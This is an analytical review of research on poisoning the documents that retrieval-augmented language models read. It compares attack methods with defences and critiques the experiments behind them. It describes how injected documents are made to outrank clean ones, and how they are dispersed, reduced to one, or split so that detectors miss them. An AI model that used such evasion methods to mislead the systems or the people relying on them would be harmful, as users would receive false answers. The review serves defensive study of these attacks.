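The approximation held fairly well in tests with three sets of added texts. With Contriever, the average angle between the shift and the question's embedding was 92° to 99°, where 90° is exactly perpendicular. With MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text, it was 96° to 99°. The added texts ranged from quite similar to the question to dissimilar, so the property does not seem to strictly require the embeddings of the question and the added text to be nearly perpendicular. However, Xian and colleagues observed the property in tests and did not derive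 it from how retrievers work.

### The 225 medical combinations

To test how widely this works, Xian and colleagues combined three medical corpora, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of added text, for a total of 225 combinations. The corpora held between 126,000 and about 2 million passages. The added texts included made-up personal details, made-up diagnoses and false passages written for general-knowledge questions. Each injected document consisted of a medical question followed by one of these texts, and counted as a success if it ranked in the top two for that question. The success rates therefore measure retrieval, not whether the answers changed.

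The success rate ranged from 58% to 100%. It was at least 95% in every combination that used MedQA, a set of long exam questions, and 58% to 64% for the short questions in BioASQ with the Contriever retriever. In a smaller test on legal questions, it was 78% to 92%. The kind of text that followed the question usually made little difference, which is consistent with orthogonal augmentation.

Question length may explain part of the variation. MedQA questions average 177 tokens and BioASQ questions 17, so a copied MedQA question makes up much more of the document. Xian and colleagues also use length to explain the high rates for PubMedQA, but its questions average only 24 tokens in their own statistics. With MedCPT, PubMedQA had a higher rate than a set of questions more than twice as long.

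The 225 combinations are not 225 independent tests. With MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 rates for one corpus match those for another corpus, more than six times its size, to two decimal places. This is odd because a larger corpus normally contains more passages that could outrank the injected one.

The attack also became less reliable when GPT-4 reworded the questions before retrieval. In the textbook corpus, success on MedQA stayed at 86% or more. Success on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, fell from 78–85% to 52–76% with MedCPT as the retriever.

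The 70° figure is specific to Contriever. With MedCPT, the clean textbook passages were only 41° to 53° from their questions, yet the attack worked about as well. The gap between a question and its clean passages therefore helps explain why the attack is possible, but its size does not predict how often the attack succeeds with a given retriever.

### When relevance looks suspicious

If clean passages usually lie about 70° from a question, a document at 25° is an outlier. The retriever ranks it highly because it is so close, but a defender can flag it for the same reason. However, some clean documents are unusually relevant too. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) plotted the embeddings of 100 questions and their retrieved documents, and found injected documents close to the questions. They warn that a filter that looks only at embeddings may confuse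 injected documents with relevant clean ones.

Kim and colleagues' own filter uses relevance only to decide which words to examine. It finds the words that contribute most to a document's similarity to the question, hides each in turn, and has a small language model estimate the probability of the hidden word. If the average probability of the least predictable words is very low, the filter drops the document. It removed at least 99.9% of the documents produced by a version of PoisonedRAG that uses an optimiser to tune their words to the retriever. On Natural Questions, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 3.5%. The filter also removed all the documents produced by *Adversarial Decoding*, although these were more fluent. Without an attack, the filter reduced the quality of search results most on MS MARCO, where a standard score fell from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132.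 Kim and colleagues did not test a plain copy of the question, whose words may be easier to predict.

Zheng and colleagues used both distances in a reranker. The system retrieves ten documents instead of five. Each document adds to the scores of the others, and adds more to those it resembles more closely. The five documents with the highest scores go to the language model. An injected document that resembles the question but not the clean documents should get a low score.

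One version also subtracts a penalty for closeness to the question. For documents i and j and question q, the strength of the link between them is

wᵢⱼ = max( sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0 )

where α sets the size of the penalty; Zheng and colleagues chose 0.4. Two documents that resemble each other mainly because both repeat the question therefore have a weak link or none.

The table gives results for the black-box PoisonedRAG attack with one injected document per question and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the language model. Each cell shows the ASR, followed by the share of questions the system answered correctly without an attack.

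| Reranking rule | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 64% | 56% / 59% | 47% / 76% |
| Similarity between documents, by embedding | 49% / 64% | 26% / 61% | 29% / 74% |
| Similarity between documents, by shared words | 45% / 57% | 14% / 65% | 17% / 75% |
| By shared words, with the penalty | 10% / 50% | 3% / 62% | 9% / 75% |

Using only distance from the clean documents, the defence stopped many of the attacks on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but few on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, so the clean documents for a question may cover different subjects and give one another little support. Adding the penalty made the defence effective on HotpotQA too, but reduced accuracy without an attack by 14 percentage points.

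In all three cases, comparing documents by shared words worked better than comparing their embeddings. The version with the penalty also measures closeness to the question by shared words, so it mainly penalises documents that copy the question. The results may not carry over to attacks that leave the question out.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction in embedding space alike, but clean documents vary much more in some directions than in others. A document may lie quite near their centre and still be unusual if it lies in a direction in which they hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each deviation against the normal amount of variation in that direction. For a document with embedding x,

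distance(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

where μ is the average embedding of a set of clean documents, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, which vary independently around an average of (0, 0) with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A document at (3, 0) is 3/3 = 1 standard deviation from the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1. A document at (0, 2) is 2/0.5 = 4 standard deviations away, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4, even though its ordinary distance from the average is only 2, compared with 3 for the first document.

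Xian and colleagues built a detector on this measure. They leave out the square root, so the two documents would score 1 and 16, but their order stays the same. The detector flags any document that scores above the 95th percentile of the clean reference set.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a small reference set gives an unreliable estimate of how they vary together. Xian and colleagues therefore mix the measured covariance S with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

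Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β × (average variance) × I

where I is the identity matrix and β lies between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the calculation more stable but brings the measure closer to ordinary distance. In the example, β = 0.2 would change the variances from 9 and 0.25 to 8.1 and 1.1, and the squared scores from 1 and 16 to 1.1 and 3.6. In the medical tests, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 lowered detection from 99% to between 95% and 98%.

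With MedCPT and with SPECTER, a retriever for scientific text, the detector caught over 98% of the injected documents, while a check of embedding length caught fewer than half. With Contriever, both methods caught over 95%. The embedding-length check may have worked there partly because Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings, and the injected documents differed in length from the clean ones. With DPR, another retriever, Kim and colleagues found that a length filter removed at most 2% of PoisonedRAG's documents. In tests by Xian and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector removed over 95% of PoisonedRAG documents.

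These detection rates depend on a clean reference set, so the operator has to decide in advance which questions to protect and collect documents for them that no attacker has altered. A library could do this for its fifty most common questions about local history. It would be much harder for a general search system, where an attacker can choose a question the operator has not thought of.

With this threshold, the detector also falsely flags about one in twenty reference documents by design, just as a perplexity filter set at the 95th percentile would. The detector could flag a larger share of clean passages on subjects the reference set does not cover.

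The injected documents in these tests were also fairly easy to tell apart from the corpus. All of them copied the question, and most continued with something that did not belong in a medical collection, such as a stranger's contact details or a false claim about Dutch holiday customs. The made-up diagnoses came closest to realistic medical documents. High detection rates for such texts do not show that the detector would catch a false dosage in a passage that reads like the rest of the textbook and does not copy the question.

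### Near, far and random documents

An injected document that lies near the clean documents should be harder for such a detector to catch. It may also be more likely to change the answer. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tested this on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, they had GPT-4o make up a wrong answer and write five documents supporting it. They then put one of these documents directly into a retrieved set of five.

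They chose the document in three ways. The near document was the one closest to the average embedding of the clean documents in the retrieved set, the far document was the one furthest from it, and the random document was picked at random from the five. A real attacker could make the same choice if the system shows its sources, since those are usually the retrieved documents.

Dekel and colleagues ran the test with standard attention and with their own defence, sparse document attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses other words in the prompt when it processes a word. In standard (causal) attention, the model can use all earlier words, including those in other retrieved documents. Sparse document attention prevents it from using one document while processing another. For a word in the third document, the model can use earlier words in that document and the instructions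 at the start of the prompt, but not the first two documents. The model can still use all the documents when it processes the question, which comes after them, and when it generates the answer.

The table gives the ASR for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using clean documents retrieved with E5.

| Model and attention | Near | Random | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 42% | 41% | 39% |
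| Qwen, standard | 51% | 50% | 46% |
| Mistral, standard | 56% | 55% | 53% |
| Llama, sparse | 23% | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen, sparse | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Mistral, sparse | 33% | 26% | 23% |

With both kinds of attention, injected documents near the clean ones succeeded more often than those far away. Dekel and colleagues conclude that attacks become more effective as this distance shrinks.

### Whether closer is more effective

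The effect is small in ordinary systems, which use standard attention. The gap between near and far documents was three percentage points for Llama and Mistral and five for Qwen. Chance could easily produce a three-point gap between two separate samples of 1,000 questions. The near and far runs used the same questions, so a paired test would be more sensitive, but Dekel and colleagues report significance tests only for the difference between the two kinds of attention. The gaps are, however, in the same direction for all three models.

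The gap under sparse attention was larger, at eight to ten points, but it almost disappeared when the clean documents came from other retrievers. With Contriever, near and far documents had the same ASR for Llama (30%) and Mistral (41%), and differed by two points for Qwen. With BM25, the gap was zero for Llama and three points for both Mistral and Qwen. Under standard attention, the gap was also three or four points with Contriever, but with BM25 it was zero for Llama, one point for Qwen and ten for Mistral.

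Results also vary between runs for unexplained reasons. Llama with sparse attention had an ASR of 17% with random documents in the main comparison, but 25% and 27% in two other experiments that appear to use the same settings. A gap of eight points between near and far documents is no larger than this variation.

The effect may be stronger than the experiment measured. Each pool held only five documents, which the same model wrote to support the same answer. In the example Dekel and colleagues print, all five are promotional paragraphs with much the same wording. The near and far documents were probably not very far apart, so the experiment could not show the effect of a large change in distance. It also could not separate the effect of position from that of content. The document nearest to the clean ones may share more names and details with them, which could make its claim more convincing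 regardless of its embedding.

Dekel and colleagues got a similar result from a more direct test, in which they showed GPT-4o the clean documents and had it write an injected document that overlapped with them as much as possible. This deliberate imitation raised the ASR very little. With Llama and standard attention, the document had an ASR of 43.8%, compared with 41% for a random document from the original pool. With sparse attention, the figures were 17.8% and 17%.

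Dekel and colleagues' other evidence comes from dividing the questions into two groups. A question belonged to the distant group if its injected document was further from the centre of the clean documents than the two furthest-apart clean documents were from each other, and to the near group otherwise. To get enough distant cases, they used far documents in the main version of this analysis, and they measured distance with the language model's own embeddings.

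They ran this comparison for nine combinations of model and retriever. Under sparse attention, the distant group had a lower ASR in all nine, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Under standard attention, its ASR was lower in four and higher in five, and none of the differences was significant. For Llama only, they also measured distance with the retriever's embeddings instead. The distant group then had a significantly lower ASR with E5 (32% against 40%) but not with the other two retrievers.

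Even the consistent results under sparse attention are hard to interpret, because the two groups contain different questions. A question is more likely to fall in the distant group when its clean documents lie close together. Such documents may agree with one another and repeat the right answer, which would make the question harder to attack wherever the injected document lay. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. With Llama, BM25 and standard attention, the system answered 32% of the distant group correctly and 18% of the near group, although the ASR was almost the same in both.

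### Why blocking links between documents helps

Sparse document attention lowered the ASR for near, far and random documents, and for Llama it cut the rate by almost half even for near documents. It also worked with a much larger Llama model of 70 billion parameters, lowering the ASR on Natural Questions from 39% to 18%. It requires no retraining, but the operator must be able to change the model's attention, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

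Dekel and colleagues propose that standard attention lets an injected document distort how the model represents the clean ones. To test this, they had Llama process the retrieved set separately under standard and sparse attention, and saved its internal representation of each clean document. The model then answered from one of these representations at a time, with the other documents hidden. On average, it gave the correct answer's first token a probability of 4.9% with representations from standard attention and 6% with those from sparse attention, a statistically significant difference.

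This shows that links between documents made the clean ones less useful to the model, but not that the injected document was responsible. In standard attention, a word can draw only on earlier words. In the main experiments, the injected document came last, so it could not have affected the clean documents before it. If the test of internal representations used the same order, the clean documents must have interfered with one another.

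If the proposed cause is correct, sparse attention should also help more when the injected document comes first, because standard attention would then let that document affect every clean one. The results of a separate experiment on Natural Questions with E5 do not support this prediction. The defence lowered the ASR by 14 points for Llama, 19 for Qwen and 16 for Mistral when the injected document came first, and by 18, 15 and 16 points when it came last. The average reduction was about 16 points in both positions. An injected document in last place may instead benefit from attending to the clean ones, which sparse attention would also prevent. Attention can also be used to detect injected documents. *When Context Bites* (2026) trains a detector on attention patterns.

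Blocking the links lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Dekel and colleagues gave the three models HotpotQA questions with only the clean documents needed to answer them. Accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. Briefly training the models further on 1,000 examples with sparse attention restored accuracy to at least its original level in all three.

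### The order and number of documents

An injected document's place in the prompt affected the answer about as much as its distance from the clean documents did. With E5, five documents and standard attention, the ASR varied as follows.

| Model | Injected document first | Random place | Last, next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 42% | 41% | 45% |
| Qwen | 51% | 47% | 54% |
| Mistral | 49% | 50% | 55% |

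Placing the injected document last rather than first raised the attack success rate by three to six percentage points. The advantage was less consistent when the clean documents came from other retrievers. With Contriever, for example, the attack success rate for Llama was 57% when the injected document was last and 58% when it was first.

The operator decides the order of the retrieved documents in the prompt, but an attacker may be able to predict it. For example, some systems could place the highest-ranked document next to the question. Copying the question into a document would then also help it get the most influential position.

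An injected document has less effect when more documents are retrieved. When Dekel and colleagues placed one injected document directly in the retrieved set, increasing the set from five documents to ten lowered the attack success rate against Llama on Natural Questions from 41% to 36% with standard attention, and from 17% to 10% with sparse attention.

The result was different when they added the document to the whole corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages and ran the retriever. On Natural Questions with standard attention, retrieving ten documents instead of five raised the ASR from 32% to 36% for Llama, from 35% to 38% for Qwen and from 36% to 41% for Mistral. Retrieving more documents weakens the injected document's influence but makes it more likely to be included. For Llama, dividing the overall ASR by its ASR when the document was retrieved suggests that the document reached the top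 five for about 78% of the questions and the top ten for nearly all of them. This is a rough estimate because the document's place in the prompt may have differed between the two experiments.

On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, retrieving ten documents instead of five lowered the ASR by three to five points under standard attention, even when the retriever searched the whole corpus. For Llama on HotpotQA with five documents, the ASR was almost the same whether the injected document was added to the corpus (67%) or placed directly in the retrieved set (68%). The retriever was probably selecting it nearly every time, so retrieving more documents could only dilute its influence.

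## Many similar documents, one document, or a claim split across several

An attacker has to decide how many documents to inject for each question. Several documents that support the same false answer are more persuasive than one and leave less room for clean documents in the retrieved set. But they resemble one another, which a defender can detect. A single document avoids that problem but has to outweigh the clean documents on its own. An attacker can also split the claim across several documents so that none of them states the false answer.

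### Why injected documents cluster

Suppose an attacker injects five documents saying that the Marrow Point lighthouse opened in 1902. All five give the same name and year, they may all copy the same question, and one language model probably wrote them all. The collection's clean documents mention the lighthouse for different reasons, so a keeper's log, a ferry notice and a parish history may have little in common beyond its name.

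Jin and colleagues compared the five PoisonedRAG documents for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. Documents written for the same question consistently had a high cosine similarity, while the similarity of randomly chosen clean documents varied widely around a lower average. This is an easy comparison, because most randomly chosen documents concern unrelated subjects. A large corpus also holds many clean documents that closely resemble one another. When Jin and colleagues linked every document to its ten nearest neighbours and flagged any three that were all linked to one another, they flagged 99.5% of the clean passages. Injected documents written for the same question are still usually much more alike than the clean documents in such groups.

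### How CleanBase finds a group

CleanBase, the detector that Jin and colleagues built on this difference, searches the whole corpus before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then takes half of these links at random and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. It keeps only the links with a similarity above

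τ = μ + 2.5σ

Finally, it looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another, and flags every document in them.

If the links had a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold would be 0.90. Three injected documents with pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91 would form a clique. If the lowest were 0.89, CleanBase would drop that link and flag none of the three. With five injected documents, one weak link matters less because there are ten possible groups of three.

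Jin and colleagues also derive a limit on the share of injected documents that CleanBase can miss. The limit depends on the cube of the share of injected pairs above the threshold, because a group of three needs three links. The guaranteed detection rate is at most 73% (0.9³) if 90% of pairs are above the threshold, and at most 22% if 60% are. The actual detection rate can be higher, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the injected documents become less alike.

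The table shows CleanBase's results for PoisonedRAG with five documents per question.

| Corpus | Clean documents | Clean documents flagged | Black-box documents missed | White-box documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5,416,568 | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
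| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,674 | about 1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| SciFact (science) | 5,183 | 0.1–0.3% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

On most corpora, CleanBase missed many more white-box documents than black-box ones. Jin and colleagues explain that the white-box attack tunes each document to the question separately, without making the documents resemble one another. On Natural Questions, removing the flagged documents lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 88% to 12% for the black-box attack, but only from 91% to 73% for the white-box one. But Kim and colleagues' word-based filter caught nearly all documents of the white-box kind.

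Detection also depends heavily on the embedding model. These results come from a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, which the tested RAG system also used for retrieval. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 41.6% of the black-box documents when it used the original Contriever and 92.6% when it used another model, ANCE. An operator who does not know how an attacker writes documents may have trouble choosing a model that shows their resemblance.

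### What false alarms cost

On HotpotQA, CleanBase flagged 4% of the clean passages, or about 209,000. Jin and colleagues tested whether the system could do without such passages. The retriever still found a correct document for 65.7% of ordinary questions on average across the six corpora, down from 66.0%.

They also wrote questions about clean documents that at least one of three detectors, including CleanBase, had wrongly flagged, which should be a harder test. But on Natural Questions, one of the other detectors had flagged 35.9% of the clean passages, compared with CleanBase's 1.8%, so most of the questions were probably about passages that CleanBase had kept.

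SciFact offers a better test because all three detectors flagged few documents there. With CleanBase, the retriever found the source document for 78.3% of questions, down from 100% without it. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only 23 questions, so the figure is rough.

The answer-quality score on SciFact fell only from 87.7 to 86.3, but this score, which measures how close an answer's embedding is to that of a reference answer, is not very sensitive. PromptGuard, the detector with the most false alarms, cut the share of source documents found from 93.8% to 10.3% on average across the corpora, yet the answer score fell only from 83.4 to 73.8. The small drop on SciFact is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a corpus can lose the flagged documents without much harm to answers.

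### What it costs to spread out

An attacker who knows about CleanBase can inject fewer documents or make them less alike. Jin and colleagues tried both, with Llama 2 as the generator. When a language model rewrote the black-box documents to be as different as possible, CleanBase missed 20.3% of them on average. Without a defence, the rewriting lowered the ASR from 52.7% to 46.8%, and CleanBase lowered it to 20.0%.

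A stronger attacker, who knew the detector's embedding model and optimised the documents against it, did much better. CleanBase missed 96.1% of these documents, and the ASR with the detector in place was 37.3%. However, the optimisation made the attack less effective when there was no defence, lowering the ASR from 48.8% to 38.7%. The attack weakened most on Natural Questions, where the injected documents' share of the retrieved set fell from 97% to 53%.

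CleanBase cannot find a clique when an attacker injects only one or two documents per question. On FiQA, reducing the number of black-box documents from five to two lowered the ASR without a defence from 42% to 29%. Jin and colleagues see these losses as a sign that CleanBase is robust, but an attacker who knows it is in use would readily accept them, because CleanBase would remove most of the documents in a larger, more detectable set.

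*CamoDocs* derives a general limit on how far injected documents can spread out while staying near the question. Let x₁ to xₙ be the documents' embeddings, c their average and q the question's embedding. Then

(1/n) Σ |xⱼ − q|² = (1/n) Σ |xⱼ − c|² + |c − q|²

The left side is the documents' average squared distance from the question. The first term on the right is the documents' dispersion, which is their average squared distance from their own centre. The last term cannot be negative, so the dispersion cannot exceed the average squared distance from the question.

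For example, if the question is at (0, 0) and two documents are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), each document's squared distance from the question is 10. The documents' centre is at (3, 0), so the dispersion is 1 and the squared distance from the centre to the question is 9.

Documents that copy the question lie very close to it, so they must also lie close to one another. The limit is much looser if the clean documents are far from the question, because an injected document can then outrank them without being very close itself. Suppose five injected documents have embeddings of length 1 and all lie at an angle θ to the question. Their average cosine similarity to one another is then at least

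(5 cos²θ − 1) / 4

This minimum is 0.78 at 25°, the angle in the earlier example of a document near the question. At 65°, just close enough to outrank clean passages at 70°, it is about −0.03, so the documents would not need to resemble one another at all. The trade-off is therefore severe for an attacker who copies the question, but can be mild for one who leaves it out and faces weak competition.

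### Dispersed documents and TrustRAG

The CamoDocs attack is designed to keep injected documents from forming a cluster. Each one combines correct material with material that supports the false answer, and the attack changes some words to spread the documents' embeddings. It injects ten documents per question, while the system retrieves five.

The main clustering defence in these tests is TrustRAG, which filters the documents retrieved for a user's question. It divides them into two groups and removes a group if its members' similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.88 by default. It also removes documents that conflict with what the language model learned in training.

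Most of the difference came from the changed words. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed documents had an ASR of 11.5% under TrustRAG before the attack changed any words and 28.7% afterwards. Changing the same number of words at random spread the documents less and gave an ASR of 16.3%. Copying the question into the finished documents lowered the ASR from 29.1% to 10.4%, as expected from the trade-off. A version of TrustRAG that groups documents by density, instead of always making two groups, did worse against the attack, with ASRs of 37% to 39%. It treated at least 95% of the retrieved documents as unconnected points.

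On HotpotQA, CamoDocs had an average attack success rate of 61.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 across seven defences. PoisonedRAG averaged 44.8% and 42.6%. Much of this difference comes from one defence, a filter that looks for a copied question, which stops PoisonedRAG but not CamoDocs. Across the other six defences, CamoDocs averaged 59.5% and PoisonedRAG 50.8% with GPT-5.4-mini, and 52.2% and 49.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

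Spreading the documents out helps only if the retriever still selects them. The advantage also does not extend to the other two benchmarks, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, on which *CamoDocs* reports only open models. With Llama-3.1-8B, PoisonedRAG averaged 41.9% over the seven defences on Natural Questions, compared with 31.6% for CamoDocs. On MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG averaged 42.9% and CamoDocs 24.7%.

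The next table shows the ASR under TrustRAG alone, again with Llama-3.1-8B. It includes CorruptRAG, which normally injects one document per question.

| Attack | Documents per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 8.2% | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 29.1% | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 30.0% | 17.1% | 18.5% |

A single CorruptRAG document did at least as well as ten dispersed CamoDocs documents. The same was true with the other two open models on all three benchmarks, though CamoDocs did better with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the attacker injected ten CorruptRAG documents instead of one, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 30.0% to 8.3%.

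### What TrustRAG removes

Of the defences compared, TrustRAG held CamoDocs to the lowest attack success rate, but it also removes clean documents. *CamoDocs* measured this drawback on NeoQA, a benchmark of questions about made-up news events. A language model cannot have learned the answers in training, so it has to rely on the documents.

Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents on NeoQA, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% scored by a system with no documents. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 12.8% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. But the model answered 37.2% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents, so the damage is much less visible on that dataset.

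Changing the similarity threshold did not solve the problem, as accuracy on NeoQA stayed between 4.3% and 12.6% across ten settings from 0.10 to 0.99. Even at 0.99, when the clustering step should remove only groups of nearly identical documents, TrustRAG removed 63.9% of the retrieved set. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the other step, which compares documents with the model's internal knowledge. NeoQA's documents report fictional events, so that knowledge would not support them.

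NeoQA is an extreme case, with a corpus of only 1,440 articles about invented events, but a company's internal documents or this week's news would also be unfamiliar to a model. Jin and colleagues found a similar drawback on more familiar material. With TrustRAG, the system kept at least one correct document for 60.4% of ordinary HotpotQA questions, down from 81.0%. TrustRAG also raised the average time per question from 8.4 to 19.9 seconds, whereas CleanBase runs in advance.

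### One document per question

If an attacker injects only one document, a clustering defence has no similar injected documents to group it with, but its text must mislead the model without support from others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced CorruptRAG because they considered PoisonedRAG's five documents per question unrealistic. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined, fewer than three of the top five clean documents were relevant, so five injected documents would easily outnumber the relevant ones.

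The CorruptRAG experiments limited every attack to one document per question and tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The two versions of CorruptRAG had attack success rates between 84% and 98% on the three benchmarks, compared with 52% to 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG. The retriever selected both attacks' documents almost every time, so the difference came from their text. Presenting the correct answer as outdated partly made up for the lack of supporting documents.

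A language model asked to identify malicious documents one at a time was not an effective defence against CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions, it caught 10% of CorruptRAG's documents and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones, but it caught 95% of documents that contained an explicit instruction to the model. Zhang and colleagues did not test a clustering defence.

*DenialRAG* compared five single-document attacks on newer models, using only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The paper's own attack, also called DenialRAG, states the correct answer and rejects it. No attack was best in every case. With GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG succeeded 69% to 91% of the time across the three benchmarks, and DenialRAG 31% to 44%. With the much smaller Mistral-7B, DenialRAG did better, at 86% to 94% against CorruptRAG's 70% to 85%. With GPT-5.2, a direct instruction to the model succeeded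 91% to 99% of the time. Results for one attack on one model are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous single documents are in general.

*DenialRAG* also found TrustRAG much less effective than *CamoDocs* did. With Llama-3.1-8B, CorruptRAG's ASR under TrustRAG was 53% on Natural Questions, 67% on HotpotQA and 54% on MS MARCO, two to three times the figures in the *CamoDocs* tests. The papers used different versions of CorruptRAG and chose their questions differently, but it is unclear whether this explains such a large gap.

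Other defences work better against one document than against many. RobustRAG has the language model process the retrieved documents separately and combines the results, so the other documents should outweigh a single injected one. With GPT-5.2, it lowered DenialRAG's ASR from 69% to 15% on Natural Questions and from 77% to 37% on HotpotQA. The method assumes injected documents make up less than half of the retrieved set. In the *CamoDocs* tests, where injected documents could fill the whole set, PoisonedRAG still had an ASR of 52.4% on HotpotQA with GPT-5.4-mini.

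An outlier filter has a similar weakness, because a clean document may look like the outlier when most of the retrieved documents are injected. *CamoDocs* tested a filter that removes the two most unusual of the five retrieved documents. On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, CorruptRAG still had an attack success rate of 27.2% with this filter, and PoisonedRAG had 64.7%.

### One document against two

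Dekel and colleagues tested RAGDefender, a filter that uses similarities between retrieved documents, against one, two and three injected documents. They put the documents directly into the retrieved set, so they did not test whether the documents would be retrieved. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama on two benchmarks.

| Injected documents | Size of retrieved set | HotpotQA: no defence → RAGDefender | Natural Questions: no defence → RAGDefender |
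|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 68% → 70% | 41% → 33% |
| 2 | 5 | 77% → 32% | 52% → 19% |
| 1 | 10 | 66% → 25% | 36% → 18% |
| 2 | 10 | 77% → 28% | 47% → 19% |
| 3 | 10 | 82% → 38% | 55% → 20% |

With five documents in the set, adding a second injected document made the attack stronger without a defence but much weaker against the RAGDefender filter. On HotpotQA, the filter barely changed the ASR with one injected document but more than halved it with two. With one, it also lowered the rate of correct answers from 15% to 10%, so it was probably removing clean documents and keeping the injected one. With two, it raised the rate of correct answers from 11% to 21%.

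The single document lost this advantage when the set contained ten documents. RAGDefender lowered the ASR on HotpotQA to 25% for one injected document and 28% for two. A single document can therefore escape this kind of defence in a small retrieved set but not necessarily in a larger one. Dekel and colleagues do not explain the change, but a set of ten may usually contain enough similar clean documents for the filter to identify the injected one as the exception.

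The positions of the documents also differed. A single document always came last, next to the question, while multiple documents appeared in random positions. In the same paper's position tests, coming last added only a few percentage points. That is too little to explain the gap between 70% and 32%, but it could easily hide or create a gap as small as the one between 25% and 28%.

Adding a second defence can also raise the ASR. With one injected document among five on HotpotQA, the sparse document attention of Dekel and colleagues lowered the ASR to 41%, but adding RAGDefender raised it to 50%. With two injected documents, the same addition lowered the ASR from 63% to 28%. An operator who doesn't know how many documents an attacker will inject can't tell in advance whether combining the two defences will help.

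The table also leaves out an attacker's other reason to inject more than one document, which is that each additional document is another chance to be retrieved. This matters most when the injected text does not copy the question.

### Claims split across documents

All the attacks so far include at least one document that states the false answer. An attacker can avoid this by splitting the claim. In the lighthouse collection, one injected document might give a false opening date for a different lighthouse, while another says that the two lighthouses opened in the same year. Neither gives a date for Marrow Point, but a language model that reads both can work out the attacker's answer.

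*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested an attack of this kind with two injected documents and a retrieved set of ten. The main generator was Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The table compares the attack's ASR with that of PoisonedRAG, also limited to two documents. Each cell gives the results for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in that order.

| Detector | What it looks for | InceptionRAG | PoisonedRAG |
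|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88% / 90% / 83% | 32% / 76% / 51% |
| AVFilter | Unusual attention to one document | 72% / 75% / 60% | 17% / 49% / 37% |
| FilterRAG | Unusually frequent keywords | 41% / 15% / 57% | 3% / 12% / 37% |
| MIS | Contradictions between documents | 57% / 79% / 76% | 20% / 65% / 50% |
| RAGForensics | Documents that a language model judges malicious | 48% / 51% / 54% | 9% / 13% / 8% |
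| RAGDefender | Similarity between documents | 29% / 24% / 42% | 1% / 13% / 7% |

The two attacks started with very different success rates, so the fairest comparison is the share of its original ASR that each kept. The loss of signal is clearest for RAGForensics, under which InceptionRAG kept 55% to 65% of its original ASR, compared with 16% to 28% for PoisonedRAG. This would be expected if each document looks harmless to a language model checking it for signs of an attack. MIS was weak against both attacks, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of splitting the claim. The results for AVFilter and FilterRAG varied by benchmark.

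RAGDefender remained the most effective detector against InceptionRAG on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and was second to FilterRAG on HotpotQA. Splitting a claim removes the false statement from each document, but the documents still target the same question. InceptionRAG also adds text to the beginning and end of both documents to help the retriever find them, which probably makes them more alike. CleanBase could not flag the two as a pair because it needs at least three documents.

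Splitting the claim accounts for only part of InceptionRAG's success. The two documents also contain text that makes the model more likely to trust and combine them. Without this text, the ASR with Gemini 2.0 Flash was 42% on Natural Questions, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS MARCO. With one fixed version of the text for all questions, it was 50%, 65% and 22%, which is no consistent improvement.

Most of the gain came from repeated attempts. The attacker could query the live system up to 25 times per question and change the added text until the attack worked, even after a detector had blocked an earlier attempt. Successful attacks usually averaged only about two queries, but PoisonedRAG's attacker never queries the system, so the attackers in the table did not have equal access. The results measure InceptionRAG as a whole and overstate what an attacker could achieve just by splitting a claim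 in two.

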